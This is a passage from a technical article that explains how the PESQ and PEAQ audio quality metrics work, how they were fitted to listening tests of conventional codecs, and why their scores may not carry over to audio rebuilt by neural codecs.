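# Can perceptual quality metrics fitted to codec distortions grade new AI outputs?

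## What a perceptual quality metric predicts, and what it means for one to be valid

A perceptual quality metric is a computer program that predicts how people would rate the quality of a sound, picture or video. In audio, the best-known examples are PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), for telephone speech, and PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality), for music and other full-bandwidth sound. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, made both of them standards around 2000. Their developers collected recordings that telephone networks and codecs (systems that compress sound and then rebuild it) had damaged in known ways, had listeners rate them, and adjusted the programs until the scores came close to the ratings.

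Engineers now also run PESQ and PEAQ on audio made by neural networks. A neural codec, for example, uses a trained network to rebuild speech from a very compact code, and it makes new kinds of errors. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) lists changes in the speaker's voice, wrong speech sounds and inappropriate intonation, all of which can occur in clean, human-sounding audio. Both metrics still give such a recording a score. How well does that score predict listeners' judgments, and for which decisions is it good enough?

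### The listening tests behind the scores

Listening tests are the reliable way to find out how something sounds, but they are slow. For the most exacting kind, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) suggests about 20 expert listeners, sessions of 10 to 15 trials lasting no more than 20 to 30 minutes, and breaks between sessions at least as long as the sessions themselves. A team developing a codec cannot easily do this at every stage, as *Objective Measures of Perceptual Audio Quality Reviewed* (Torcoli, Kastner and Herre, 2021) points out. Two runs of a listening test also seldom match exactly, while a program gives the same recording the same score every time. *Objective estimators for perceptual quality*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University, counts this as an advantage of programs.

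Simple physical measurements can't replace listeners' ratings, because they include a lot that people don't hear. In the standard example, from *PEAQ* (Thiede, Treurniet and colleagues, 2000), noise whose spectrum follows that of the music is almost inaudible even when the music is only 13 decibels stronger. A metric therefore has to predict a rating, which depends on the test the listeners took. Three kinds of test matter here.

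The simplest listening test is absolute category rating, which goes back to telephone testing and ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). A listener hears one recording and picks one of five labels from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5). The average over listeners is the mean opinion score, or MOS, which PESQ predicts. The test is cheap and works for any number of systems, but it distinguishes poorly between high-quality ones. When Lechler and Balić tested four strong codecs this way, with a fairly good codec as the low-quality comparison, the ratings could not separate any codec from the one ranked next to it. Because listeners don't hear the original, they also may not mark down a codec that cleanly replaces one speech sound with another.

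A MOS also means little unless you know what else the panel heard, because listeners tend to use the whole scale and give low marks to the worst of a good group. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) repeated a test of 187 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion systems with smaller and smaller groups of the best ones, down to 11. One system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale between the first test and the last, although its recordings were the same. Some systems also changed places, but only where the original test had found no statistically significant difference between them.

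The second test, ITU standard BS.1116, is more exacting. An expert listener switches freely between the original recording and two others, which are the original again and the processed version, in random order. The listener grades those two on a continuous scale from 5.0 ("imperceptible" impairment) down to 1.0 ("very annoying"). Subtracting the original's grade from the processed version's gives 0 when nobody can hear a change and about −4 when the change is very annoying. PEAQ's output, the Objective Difference Grade (ODG), is a prediction of this difference. BS.1116 can pick up faint flaws that other tests miss. It does badly at telling poor systems apart, because listeners compare each one only with the original, and two bad codecs can sound much alike next to a clean original.

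MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), defined in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), fills the gap between the two. The listener has every system's version of a recording available at once, along with the labelled original, an unlabelled copy of it, and two muffled versions called anchors, which keep only frequencies below 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz respectively. The listener scores each version from 0 to 100. Direct comparison helps listeners make fine distinctions between systems of middling quality, but the standard recommends at most 12 versions per trial, so one trial cannot compare a large number of codecs. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and the standard warns that the results may be invalid if most scores are above 80.

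Anchors do not make MUSHRA scores comparable between tests either, and the ITU rules out using additional anchors to rescale results from one test to another. In *ODAQ* (2024), an open collection of rated recordings, listeners avoided both ends of the scale, and the two laboratories that ran the test got different average scores for all but one type of processing.

### Two parts of a metric

Reference-based metrics, such as PESQ and PEAQ, measure how far a test recording departs from the clean original. No-reference metrics score the recording alone, so they work where no original exists, as with a live call or a synthetic voice. Like listeners in a MOS test, they can miss a wrong word that sounds clean because they have no original to compare it with.

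PESQ and PEAQ each have two parts, a front end and a mapping. The front end models hearing by turning both recordings into something like the pattern of activity in the inner ear, then measures how the two patterns differ. The mapping turns those measurements into one score. Thiede and colleagues calibrated PEAQ's mapping, meaning that they fitted it to minimise the gap between its output and listeners' average grades on a collection of rated recordings. For the last step of PESQ's mapping, according to an ITU circular (2023), a separate 2003 standard supplied the curve that converts the raw output, which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, into numbers comparable with MOS.

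A metric's front end can still measure something useful when its mapping no longer fits. The 2f-model, which measures how well software separates a sound source from a mixture, takes two of the eleven measurements that go into PEAQ's score and combines them using newly fitted parameters. In *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs*, Lanzendörfer and Grötschla (2025) ran both metrics on clean speech from six neural systems and compared the scores with listeners' ratings from a MUSHRA test. The correlation with those ratings was 0.145 for PEAQ and 0.836 for the 2f-model. This is strong evidence that PEAQ's front end captured much of what listeners heard. The evidence that refitting alone made the difference is weaker, because the 2f-model also drops the other nine measurements and only 11 listeners remained after screening.

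### Measuring agreement with listeners

"Correlation" here usually means Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when metric scores are plotted against listener scores. With $x_i$ as the metric's score for recording $i$, $y_i$ as the listeners' average, and bars for means,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

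An $r$ of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Adding a constant to every metric score leaves $r$ unchanged.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps and looks only at order. Kendall's version takes every possible pair of recordings and counts the pairs that metric and listeners put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ recordings,

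$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's version, also common, is Pearson's coefficient applied to the ranks.

Root-mean-square error is the typical size of a miss in points on the rating scale. It squares each difference between metric and listeners, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Unlike the two correlations, it detects a constant offset. For example, a corrigendum to ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* addressed a fault in the wideband version, which fed signals to its loudness model at the wrong level and so scored speech 0.8 MOS too low on average. If a metric's only error were a constant offset of that size, its Pearson coefficient would still be 1. ITU (2020) therefore includes both measures in its framework for evaluating quality models.

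A metric can also have a high Pearson correlation with listeners' scores but rank codecs less well. Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs*, compared 45 metrics with listeners' scores over 17 codec settings. Several no-reference metrics had Pearson correlations above 0.8 but clearly lower rank correlations, because they gave nearly the same score to all the best codecs. They think the likely cause is training on MOS, because if listeners rate every good codec "excellent", the ratings contain no differences to learn. They also consider it possible that the best codecs differ from the original in ways that don't harm quality, but get lower scores in MUSHRA-style tests because of those differences.

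### Validity domains and two kinds of shift

A perceptual quality metric is valid only within its validity domain, the set of distortions, kinds of content and uses for which someone has shown that it agrees with human ratings. For PESQ, Aalto University lists transmission errors, changes in bit rate, background noise at the speaker's end and a few others, and warns that results outside the list can be unreliable. The list omits musical noise, the warbling residue that noise-reduction software often produces, although developers of such software routinely use PESQ.

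The signals in a metric's domain can also fall out of use while its program stays the same. In October 2023 ITU proposed deleting *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) from its standards because internet and 4G calls now stretch speech in time, patch over lost packets and adjust volume in ways that PESQ cannot score accurately. The deletion took effect on 5 January 2024. A score outside a metric's domain is not necessarily wrong, but nobody has checked whether such scores are accurate. ITU's guide to PESQ's successor has separate headings for "not yet validated" and "outside scope".

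A metric applied outside the data it was fitted to can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. In an input shift, the material changes but the relation between measurements and ratings stays the same. For example, a mapping fitted mostly to faint distortions may have to grade heavy ones. If the true relation still holds for heavy distortions, the only danger is that the fitted curve is inaccurate where it had few examples. In a relation shift, the same measurements correspond to different ratings. For example, an old codec may add a hiss to a consonant, while a neural codec regenerates the consonant's fine texture. The front end might measure equal differences from the original in both cases, even though listeners dislike the hiss and don't notice the changed texture.

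Statisticians call these covariate shift and concept shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the first as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, and the second as a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of ratings for a given input. Researchers can detect an input shift from the new recordings alone, but they need people to rate those recordings to detect a relation shift.

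The two can be impossible to tell apart. If a neural codec produces a combination of measurements that never occurred in the calibration recordings, there are no old ratings to compare with the new ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual measure of a change in the relation is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. The mapping still produces a score there by extending its curve past the last data point.

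### Three uses that can fail separately

People use a perceptual quality metric in three ways. They use its absolute score, for instance to check that a phone service stays above 3.5. They rank systems within one family, such as two versions of the same neural codec. They also rank systems across families, for instance to decide whether a neural codec should replace a conventional one.

Take an invented metric that matches listeners exactly on conventional codecs and scores every neural codec 0.5 too low.

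| Codec | Listeners' MOS | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Conventional B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Conventional C | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Neural A | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Neural B | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Neural C | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Within each family, both correlations are 1. A team working only on neural codecs could use this metric to pick the better version every time and never discover the error, but the absolute scores would be useless to it unless it knew about the offset. Across families, the metric ranks the wrong codec higher whenever listeners rate a neural codec above a conventional one by less than 0.5, and it scores the two equally when the lead is exactly 0.5. For example, listeners rate Neural C highest here, but the metric ranks Conventional C first.

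Pooling all six codecs hides most of this. Pearson's coefficient is 0.83, and the root-mean-square error is only 0.35, because half the errors are zero. The best of the 45 metrics that Mack and colleagues tested reached 0.87, although they correlated scores for 1,700 single recordings rather than codec averages. Kendall's coefficient is 0.6 because the metric ranks three of the fifteen pairs differently from listeners, and each of those three contains one neural and one conventional codec. Somebody choosing between the families needs to look at those pairs, which a single pooled figure does not show.

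Other errors would affect different uses of the metric. If it scored both families 0.5 too low, every ranking would stay the same and only the absolute scores would be wrong. If it went flat at high quality, like the no-reference metrics above, it could still place good neural codecs above poor conventional ones, but it wouldn't help choose among the good ones. An offset that varied between neural codecs would also spoil the ranking within that family.

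To find an offset like this, one panel must rate both families in the same test. If a different panel rates each family, half a point of disagreement could easily come from the panels. Cooper and Yamagishi saw a shift more than twice that size when they changed only the listeners and the other systems in the test.

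## How PEAQ and PESQ turn two recordings into one score

In PEAQ and PESQ, each step of the front end and the mapping relies on assumptions about what distortion is like. These assumptions suited the codecs and phone lines of the 1990s, but a system that regenerates sound can break several of them.

### Preparing the recordings in PEAQ

PEAQ's Basic Version takes 11 measurements and is fast enough to run during a broadcast. Its Advanced Version takes five measurements and needs about four times as much computation. This account mostly follows the Basic Version, as ITU's *Method for objective measurements of perceived audio quality* (2023) defines it.

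PEAQ has no alignment step, so the user first has to line up the two recordings to within 24 samples, or half a millisecond at the required rate of 48,000 samples per second. The recordings have to stay aligned from start to finish. PEAQ is designed on the assumption that the output keeps the original's timing, as it does when a codec delays the whole signal by a fixed amount.

The program cuts both recordings into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples (43 milliseconds) and uses a Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency in each frame. It scales the result to the listening level and adjusts it for the outer and middle ear, which favour frequencies around 3 kHz. It then groups the frequencies into 109 bands between 80 Hz and 18 kHz. The bands are equally wide on the Bark scale, which approximates how the inner ear spaces out frequencies. For a frequency $f$ in hertz, PEAQ uses

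$$z = 7\,\operatorname{arsinh}(f/650)$$

Each band covers a quarter of a Bark, which is about 23 Hz at the bottom of the range and about 610 Hz at the top. The bands widen with frequency because the ear separates low frequencies much more finely than high ones.

PEAQ next adds a little noise to every band to represent the noise from blood flow and nerve activity that hides very faint sounds. It also spreads each band's energy into neighbouring bands, since even a pure tone excites a stretch of the inner ear. The louder a sound is, the further its energy spreads towards higher frequencies. Around 1 kHz, the spread energy falls by about 20 decibels per Bark for a sound at 20 decibels, but only by about 12 for a sound at 60. Finally, it lets energy linger for some milliseconds after a sound stops, because the ear needs time to recover its sensitivity.

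The result is an excitation pattern, a map of estimated inner-ear activity by band and frame. Most of the numbers used to calculate it come from experiments with simple tones and noises. Thiede and colleagues point out that applying them to music requires assuming that a complex sound acts like a sum of simple ones.

### PEAQ's measurements

PEAQ compares the recordings in two main ways. One, the masked-threshold method, subtracts one spectrum from the other and checks whether the original would hide the remaining error. PEAQ sets the masking threshold 3 decibels below the original's excitation up to about 2 kHz, then gradually lowers it to almost 7 decibels below at the top of the range. If the excitation in a low band is 60 decibels, for example, the threshold is 57, so an error of 50 decibels should be inaudible. The subtraction uses only the strength of each frequency, not its phase,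 so it is less sensitive to small delays.

The other method compares the two excitation patterns directly. This is closer to how hearing works and makes it easier to estimate how loud a distortion is or how it changes the sound's fluctuations over time.

Both methods treat any difference from the original as an error. BS.1116 tells listeners to do the same, so the assumption matches the test that PEAQ predicts, but it doesn't always match people's preferences. The ITU standard gives the example of equipment that removes background noise from a recording. Listeners would prefer the cleaned version if the noise was unwanted, but would rate it lower if the soft noise was the most important part. A program can't distinguish these cases without information about the recording's purpose.

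The measurements, called Model Output Variables (MOVs), fall into six groups.

| What is measured | Basic Version | Advanced Version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in fluctuation, heard as roughness | WinModDiff1, AvgModDiff1, AvgModDiff2 | RmsModDiff |
| Loudness of the distortion | RmsNoiseLoud | RmsNoiseLoudAsym |
| Error relative to the masked threshold | Total NMR, RelDistFrames | Segmental NMR |
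| Likelihood and size of audible differences | MFPD, ADB | none |
| Lost frequencies and changed tonal balance | BandwidthRef, BandwidthTest | AvgLinDist |
| Regular harmonic pattern in the error | EHS | EHS |

Three of them show how the calculations work.

Total NMR (noise-to-mask ratio) divides the error's energy in each band by the masked threshold, averages the ratios over all bands and frames, and converts the average to decibels. Because it averages before converting, a few strong errors dominate. If the error is 10 decibels below the threshold in nine bands and 10 decibels above it in a tenth, the result is +0.4 decibels, whereas averaging the decibel values directly would give −8.

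Average distorted block (ADB) measures how far the differences exceed what a listener could just notice. Let $e$ be the difference in decibels between the two excitation patterns in one band of one frame, and $s$ the smallest difference a listener can detect at that level. In the tidier notation of Kabal (2003), in *An Examination and Interpretation of ITU-R BS.1387*, the probability of detection is

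$$p = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(|e|/s)^b}$$

where $b$ is 4 if the processed sound is weaker than the original and 6 otherwise. When $e$ equals $s$, the probability is 50% either way. At 1.2 times $s$, it is 87% for added energy and 76% for lost energy. This is one of several places where PEAQ gives more weight to added sound than to missing sound.

PEAQ combines the bands as if a listener had a separate, independent chance of noticing each one. With a 1% chance in each of 109 bands, the probability of noticing something in the frame is 67%. To measure the size of the differences, however, the program first rounds each one down to a whole number of decibels, so that many tiny ones do not add up. It then divides by $s$ and sums over bands and frames to get a total $Q$. With $N$ as the number of frames where the combined probability exceeds 50%,

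$$\mathrm{ADB} = \log_{10}(Q/N)$$

If 50 frames pass that limit and $Q$ is 5,000, ADB is 2.

The standard includes all valid frames in $Q$, but Kabal includes only those above 50%. If the remaining frames added 700 to the total in this example, ADB would rise from 2.00 to 2.06. Kabal found many such ambiguities in the standard and concluded that nobody could build a conforming version of PEAQ from its text alone. In practice, the differences between versions can be small. Delgado and Herre (2022), in *Can we still use PEAQ?*, compared the MOVs from their own version with those from an existing PEAQ program, and the typical gap was at most 5% of each MOV's standard deviation.

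The modulation differences measure changes in how the sound fluctuates. For each band, PEAQ computes a modulation value $M$, which is roughly how fast the loudness is changing relative to how loud the sound is. It then compares the processed value with the original:

$$d = w\,\frac{|M_{\text{test}} - M_{\text{ref}}|}{c + M_{\text{ref}}}$$

For AvgModDiff1, $w$ and $c$ are both 1. For AvgModDiff2, $c$ is 0.01, and $w$ is 1 for added fluctuation but 0.1 for lost fluctuation. PEAQ averages $d$ over the bands, multiplies by 100 and then averages over time, giving quiet frames less weight.

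Suppose $M$ rises from 2 to 3 in every band throughout a recording. AvgModDiff1 is then 33 and AvgModDiff2 is 50. If $M$ instead falls from 3 to 2, the values are 25 and 3.3, so AvgModDiff2 weights the added fluctuation 15 times as heavily as the lost fluctuation. The small value of $c$ also makes AvgModDiff2 very sensitive to fluctuation added to a steady sound.

The Advanced Version uses a simpler method to give added sound more weight. It estimates the loudness of what the system added and what it left out, then counts the missing part at half weight. Thiede and colleagues reason that music with some components missing still sounds like one coherent whole, but an unrelated addition can sound like a separate event and is more annoying. Hearing experiments support the general idea, but Delgado and Herre note that few studies have examined whether it holds equally for all kinds of signals.

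### From the measurements to the ODG

A small neural network combines the 11 MOVs. It first rescales each one so that 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest values in the training recordings. Three nodes then each form a weighted sum of the rescaled values and pass it through the sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sig}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum of the three results gives the distortion index, or DI:

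$$\mathrm{DI} = u_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{3} u_j\,\mathrm{sig}\!\left(v_{0j} + \sum_{i=1}^{11} v_{ij}\,\frac{x_i - x_i^{\min}}{x_i^{\max} - x_i^{\min}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of MOV number $i$, and the $u$ and $v$ terms are 40 weights fitted to listeners' grades. Despite its name, a higher DI means better quality. One more sigmoid turns it into the ODG:

$$\mathrm{ODG} = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\,\mathrm{sig}(\mathrm{DI})$$

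with $b_{\min} = -3.98$ and $b_{\max} = 0.22$. The upper limit is above zero because BS.1116 listeners sometimes mistake the processed version for the original and grade it higher.

| DI | ODG | Fall in ODG from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | |
| 2 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.88 | 0.97 |
| −1 | −2.85 | 0.97 |
| −2 | −3.48 | 0.63 |
| −3 | −3.78 | 0.30 |

A fall in DI from 0 to −1 lowers the ODG by 0.97, but a fall from −2 to −3 lowers it by only 0.30. The weights also set a floor on the DI, so no recording can score below about −3.91 on the Basic Version. This compression makes large differences between poor recordings look small, though it doesn't change the order of any two recordings. The DI therefore shows differences between poor codecs more clearly than the ODG does. Delgado and Herre add that the DI still depends on the original training data, because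 it uses the network's fitted weights.

The compression reflects PEAQ's purpose, which was mainly to grade small impairments. According to the ITU standard, its prospective users wanted the best accuracy at high quality and accepted less at lower quality. Delgado and Herre say the MOVs based on the loudness of distortion are likewise meant to be reliable only for small disturbances near the masked threshold.

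Large impairments can also push the MOVs outside the range in the network's training data. Kabal quotes a warning from two engineers, Baumgarte and Lerch, that the ODG can then go up while the quality goes down. They recommended limiting each MOV to its range. Kabal left open whether to do this, and the formula in the 2023 standard still has no such limit.

The published weights show how this can happen. As the distortion gets louder, RmsNoiseLoud pushes two of the network's three nodes toward lowering the DI and the third toward raising it. The first effect is normally stronger. But once those two nodes are close to their limits, more noise hardly changes them, while the third keeps raising the DI.

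Suppose the other ten MOVs and the fixed terms contribute 5, −2 and −1 to the three nodes' sums, which is possible with every MOV inside its normal range. With RmsNoiseLoud at the top of its range, the ODG is −3.80. If RmsNoiseLoud's rescaled value then triples and nothing else changes, the ODG *rises* to −3.19. In a real recording the other MOVs would probably change too, so this example shows a weakness in the formula but not how often it matters.

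PEAQ users can check whether each MOV for new material is within its training range. Some ordinary speech recordings fail this check. BandwidthRef, which estimates the highest frequency present in the original, averages only the frames with content above 8.1 kHz. Speech sampled 16,000 times per second has nothing above 8 kHz, so even after conversion to PEAQ's sampling rate there may be no frames to average. Passing the check doesn't guarantee a reliable score, because each MOV can be within its range while the combination is absent from the training data.

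### PESQ

PESQ is designed for conditions that PEAQ avoids. Its full ITU title includes "narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs", and networks can change a call's delay partway through, so PESQ aligns the two recordings in time as part of its own processing.

In the 2001 standard, PESQ first scales both recordings to the same level, so speech loses no points for being too loud or too quiet overall. It then applies a filter that imitates a telephone handset, on the assumption that people will listen over a phone. The wideband version, for listening over headphones, uses a much flatter filter.

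To align the recordings in time, PESQ compares how their strength rises and falls, splits the speech into utterances and finds a delay for each. It can split an utterance in two if separate delays fit better. After the main comparison, it realigns passages with very large differences and keeps the new result if the difference shrinks. PESQ assumes that the delay may jump but that the speech runs at its original speed between jumps, which is a looser assumption than PEAQ's.

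PESQ next splits both recordings into 32-millisecond frames and groups the frequencies in each frame into bands based on the Bark scale, much as PEAQ does. It partly corrects for steady differences in tonal balance and for slow changes in volume, because listeners mind these less than noise. It then converts each band's power to loudness. At ordinary levels, loudness grows roughly as power raised to the exponent 0.23, so a tenfold increase in power makes a band only about 70% louder.

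The program subtracts the original's loudness from the processed loudness in every band and frame. It ignores any difference smaller than a quarter of the quieter value and reduces larger differences by that quarter. For example, a rise from 4 to 4.8 counts as 0, and a rise from 4 to 6 counts as 1. In a loud band, the program ignores changes of up to about 4 decibels.

These differences lead to two totals. The symmetric disturbance, $D$, includes both added and missing sound. The asymmetric disturbance, $D_A$, includes only additions. To compute it, PESQ multiplies each difference by a factor that depends on how much more power the processed version has in that band:

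$$h = \left(\frac{P_{\text{test}} + 50}{P_{\text{ref}} + 50}\right)^{1.2}$$

The program sets $h$ to zero if it is below 3 and caps it at 12. Except in very quiet bands, added sound starts to count when a band's power is about 2.5 times the original, and it gets the maximum weight at about 8 times. Missing sound never enters $D_A$, so PESQ, like PEAQ, treats additions as worse than losses.

PESQ then combines the frames, giving extra weight to short, severe faults. Within each group of 20 frames, about a third of a second, it raises the disturbances to the sixth power, averages them and takes the sixth root. If one frame has a disturbance of 10 and the other 19 have none, the result is 6.1, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. It then combines the groups across the whole recording by squaring their values, averaging them and taking the square root.

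The raw score is

$$\text{raw} = 4.5 - 0.1\,D - 0.0309\,D_A$$

A recording with $D = 10$ and $D_A = 20$ loses 1.0 point for the first and 0.618 for the second, leaving 2.88.

To convert this to the MOS scale, telephone-band PESQ uses a curve that ITU (2003) fitted to ratings from a range of applications and languages:

$$\text{MOS estimate} = 0.999 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{\,4.6607 - 1.4945\,\text{raw}}}$$

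The mapping from raw PESQ scores to MOS converts the recording's 2.88 to 2.65. If the recording had the same $D$ but no additions strong enough to enter $D_A$, its raw score would be 3.5 and its MOS estimate 3.55, so the asymmetric term lowers the estimate by 0.9 points. A perfect copy gets about 4.55, since the raw score cannot exceed 4.5.

### Assumptions that regenerated sound can break

A conventional codec keeps an approximation of the signal, so its output usually stays close to the original. A neural codec's decoder can instead produce new sound that fits a compact description of the original. That description may be detailed enough at high bit rates to keep the output close, but the decoder has more to fill in at low bit rates.

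Both metrics can penalize timing changes that listeners might not mind. If a decoder produces a syllable 30 milliseconds late and then catches up, PEAQ compares different parts of the word, so some energy appears to be missing at the right moment and added slightly later. PESQ could correct the delay if it treated the syllable as a separate piece, but it could not correct for a voice that gradually speeds up and slows down.

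Treating every difference as an error causes trouble even when the timing is perfect. Take a steady hiss, and suppose a neural codec replaces it with a new hiss that has exactly the same spectrum on average. The two sound alike, but their random details differ. If each frequency component has an average energy of 1, its average magnitude is $\sqrt{\pi}/2$, or about 0.886. The average squared difference between the two versions is then

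$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.886^2 \approx 0.43$$

That puts PEAQ's error signal only 3.7 decibels below the hiss. Since the masked threshold lies 3 to 7 decibels below the excitation, the error is close to the threshold and may exceed it in some bands. ADB would probably be affected too, because the random differences in narrow bands can reach several decibels, while PEAQ's threshold for a noticeable difference is below one decibel at ordinary levels. PESQ should penalize these differences less, since it doesn't count those of up to about 4 decibels in loud bands.

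This also undermines the assumption that impairments are small. For a conventional codec, a large measured difference usually means something sounds wrong. But regenerated sound can differ from the original in almost every band and frame and still be pleasant. Its ODG could then fall to the bottom of the scale, where the formula shrinks the differences between codecs.

PESQ gives added sound extra weight on the argument that an unrelated addition stands out as a separate event. That weight is also harder to justify when a neural codec replaces one plausible texture with another. Some energy disappears and some appears elsewhere, but the listener may still hear a single voice. PESQ counts both changes in $D$ and can count the new energy again in $D_A$.

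Some of these errors make neural codecs look too good. Suppose a decoder replaces one consonant with another, changing a word, but reproduces the rest of an eight-second recording perfectly. If the wrong consonant causes a symmetric disturbance of 10 in three neighbouring frames, PESQ's averaging gives a $D$ of about 1.5 for the whole recording, which lowers the MOS estimate by only 0.1, from 4.55 to 4.45. The loss would be somewhat larger if the new consonant also added enough energy to enter $D_A$, but it would still depend on the acoustic difference and not on whether the error changes the sentence's meaning.

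## How the scores were fitted to listening panels, and what the standards left out

The weights in PEAQ and PESQ come from listening tests, so the recordings in those tests largely determine where users can trust the scores. ITU documented PEAQ's tests well enough to trace nearly every batch of recordings.

### PEAQ's competition and its databases

In 1994 ITU called for proposals for measuring audio quality. Thiede and colleagues, who developed the competing models, count seven, though ITU's history lists six. Each used a model of hearing to compare a processed recording with the original, but they took different measurements. The committee needed reliably graded recordings to tune and compare the models. It accepted only listening tests that followed BS.1116, the strict test for small impairments.

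The first collection, DB1, combined tests that ITU and the standards group MPEG ran between 1990 and 1995. The recordings had passed through codecs such as MPEG-1 Layer II, Layer III (MP3), Dolby AC-2 and MiniDisc. Some had gone through several codecs in a row, as often happens in broadcasting.

In 1996, committee members who had no model in the competition put together DB2, and panels in Norway, Denmark and Japan rated it. DB2 added older kinds of damage, such as clipping, bit errors and repeated analogue recording. Swisscom, as a neutral party, ran all the models on the new material. No model did significantly better than the others, and none met the users' requirements. The competitors therefore agreed to combine the best parts of their models into a new one. They kept one of the existing models, B3, as a benchmark.

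The joint model needed recordings that were new to its developers. For DB3, in 1997, 75 listeners in Germany, Japan and Sweden rated 84 recordings. Most had codec damage, now including damage from the newer codecs AAC and Dolby AC-3, and a few had noise or harmonic distortion. That autumn the committee gave the developers 52 recordings for training and held back the other 32. A Canadian laboratory, the Communications Research Centre, separately ran a listening test with 136 recordings from then-current codecs, none of which the developers used for training.

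That left 610 recordings for training. A network can overfit, learning the accidents of its training data as well as the general pattern. To prevent this in the Basic Version, the developers sorted the recordings by grade and dealt them into five groups, so that each group covered the whole range of quality. They trained five networks, each on four of the groups, and tracked the error on the group left out. When that error began to rise, they recorded the training error. They then trained the final network on all 610 recordings and stopped when its training error fell to the average of those five values.

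Most of this training material sounded good. For five of the training sets, ITU reports the share of recordings with an average grade above −2, which ranges from at least 63% to at least 96%. Only one set, from 1990, covered the scale fairly evenly. The network therefore had far fewer examples of heavy damage than of light damage.

### The accuracy PEAQ reached

These are the correlations between the programs' scores and the listeners' grades on the two sets of unseen recordings:

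| Test set | Recordings | Basic Version | Advanced Version | Older model B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of DB3 | 32 | 0.671 | 0.828 | 0.710 |
| Canadian test | 136 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.656 |

On the held-back part of DB3, the Basic Version correlated less well with listeners' grades than the model it was supposed to improve on. Its correlation of 0.671 left 55% of the variation in those grades unexplained. But 32 recordings are too few for a firm conclusion. If they count as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.83, which easily includes B3's result. In the more informative Canadian test, the Basic Version's interval is 0.78 to 0.88, and B3's result is well outside it.

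The developers had submitted 18 versions of the joint model, and the committee also used both sets of unseen recordings to pick two of them. For the Basic Version, it chose a candidate that had reached 0.671 on the held-back recordings over one that had reached 0.728, because the first did better on the Canadian set (0.837 against 0.779). When a test helps to select a winner, the winner's result on that test tends to be partly luck, so 0.837 is probably slightly too high.

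On DB3, the Basic Version was wrong by more than a full grade for 12 recordings and the Advanced Version for 4. All six versions on the committee's shortlist were wrong by more than 1.5 grades on one recording, a German man's speech after eight passes through MPEG Layer II. DB2 had included up to nine passes through the same codec at the same bit rate, but only with music.

ITU acknowledges much of this in the 2023 edition of the standard, which is still in force. It gives the ODG to one decimal place and warns that a difference of 0.1 between two scores may not be significant. It guarantees no particular correlation, expects accuracy to vary with the type and level of damage, and notes that a high correlation can hide unacceptable errors on individual recordings. It also says PEAQ is not generally a substitute for a formal listening test. Thiede and colleagues advise averaging the scores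 over several recordings when judging a device, because no single prediction is dependable.

The standard is much vaguer about which sounds PEAQ can grade. ITU calls the method applicable to "most types of audio signal processing equipment" and recommends it for eight uses, including codec development and comparing products before a purchase. The "Requirements and limitations" section contains only the rule about aligning the two recordings in time. The only material ITU marks as unvalidated is synthetic test signals, mathematically defined sounds such as tones, for which listeners' grades are hard to get. The standard does not list the distortions that nobody has tested. Users have to work those out from the appendix on the databases, where the newest listening test dates from 1997.

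### What held-out recordings can reveal

A held-out test is good at catching overfitting. If a network has learned the quirks of its 610 training recordings, it will make larger errors on the hidden recordings, which don't share those quirks. The test works because the hidden recordings are new but of the same kind as the training ones.

For the same reason, testing on hidden recordings can't detect errors on kinds of distortion that those recordings don't include. Two versions of PEAQ could give identical scores to every recording damaged by a conventional codec, but differ when a decoder replaces a hiss with a different but equally natural hiss, with one predicting "imperceptible" and the other "very annoying". Both would get the same correlation on DB3 and on the Canadian set, because neither set includes a neural codec. Doubling the number of hidden recordings of the same kind would not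 have helped the committee choose between them.

PEAQ's unseen recordings resembled its training data in other ways too. DB3 reused several codecs and many musical excerpts from DB2, including the castanets, a clarinet, the bagpipes and songs by Ry Cooder and Suzanne Vega. It therefore largely tested new combinations of sounds and distortions that were already in DB2. The Canadian test went further, with another laboratory, other listeners and other bit rates. But its codecs were still all of one broad type, which saves data by storing parts of the spectrum coarsely and relying on the rest of the music to mask the errors.

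These tests could reveal a modest input shift, such as a new codec with somewhat heavier errors, but they were unlikely to reveal a relation shift, in which the same measurements correspond to different ratings. The German speech recording suggests that even a small departure from the training material, from music to speech with the same codec, could cause a serious error.

### PESQ's benchmark and its list of exclusions

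The evidence for PESQ came from a benchmark that the ITU ran in 1999 and 2000. PESQ's average correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.935 both on 22 experiments that the developers had known about and on eight that they had not seen.

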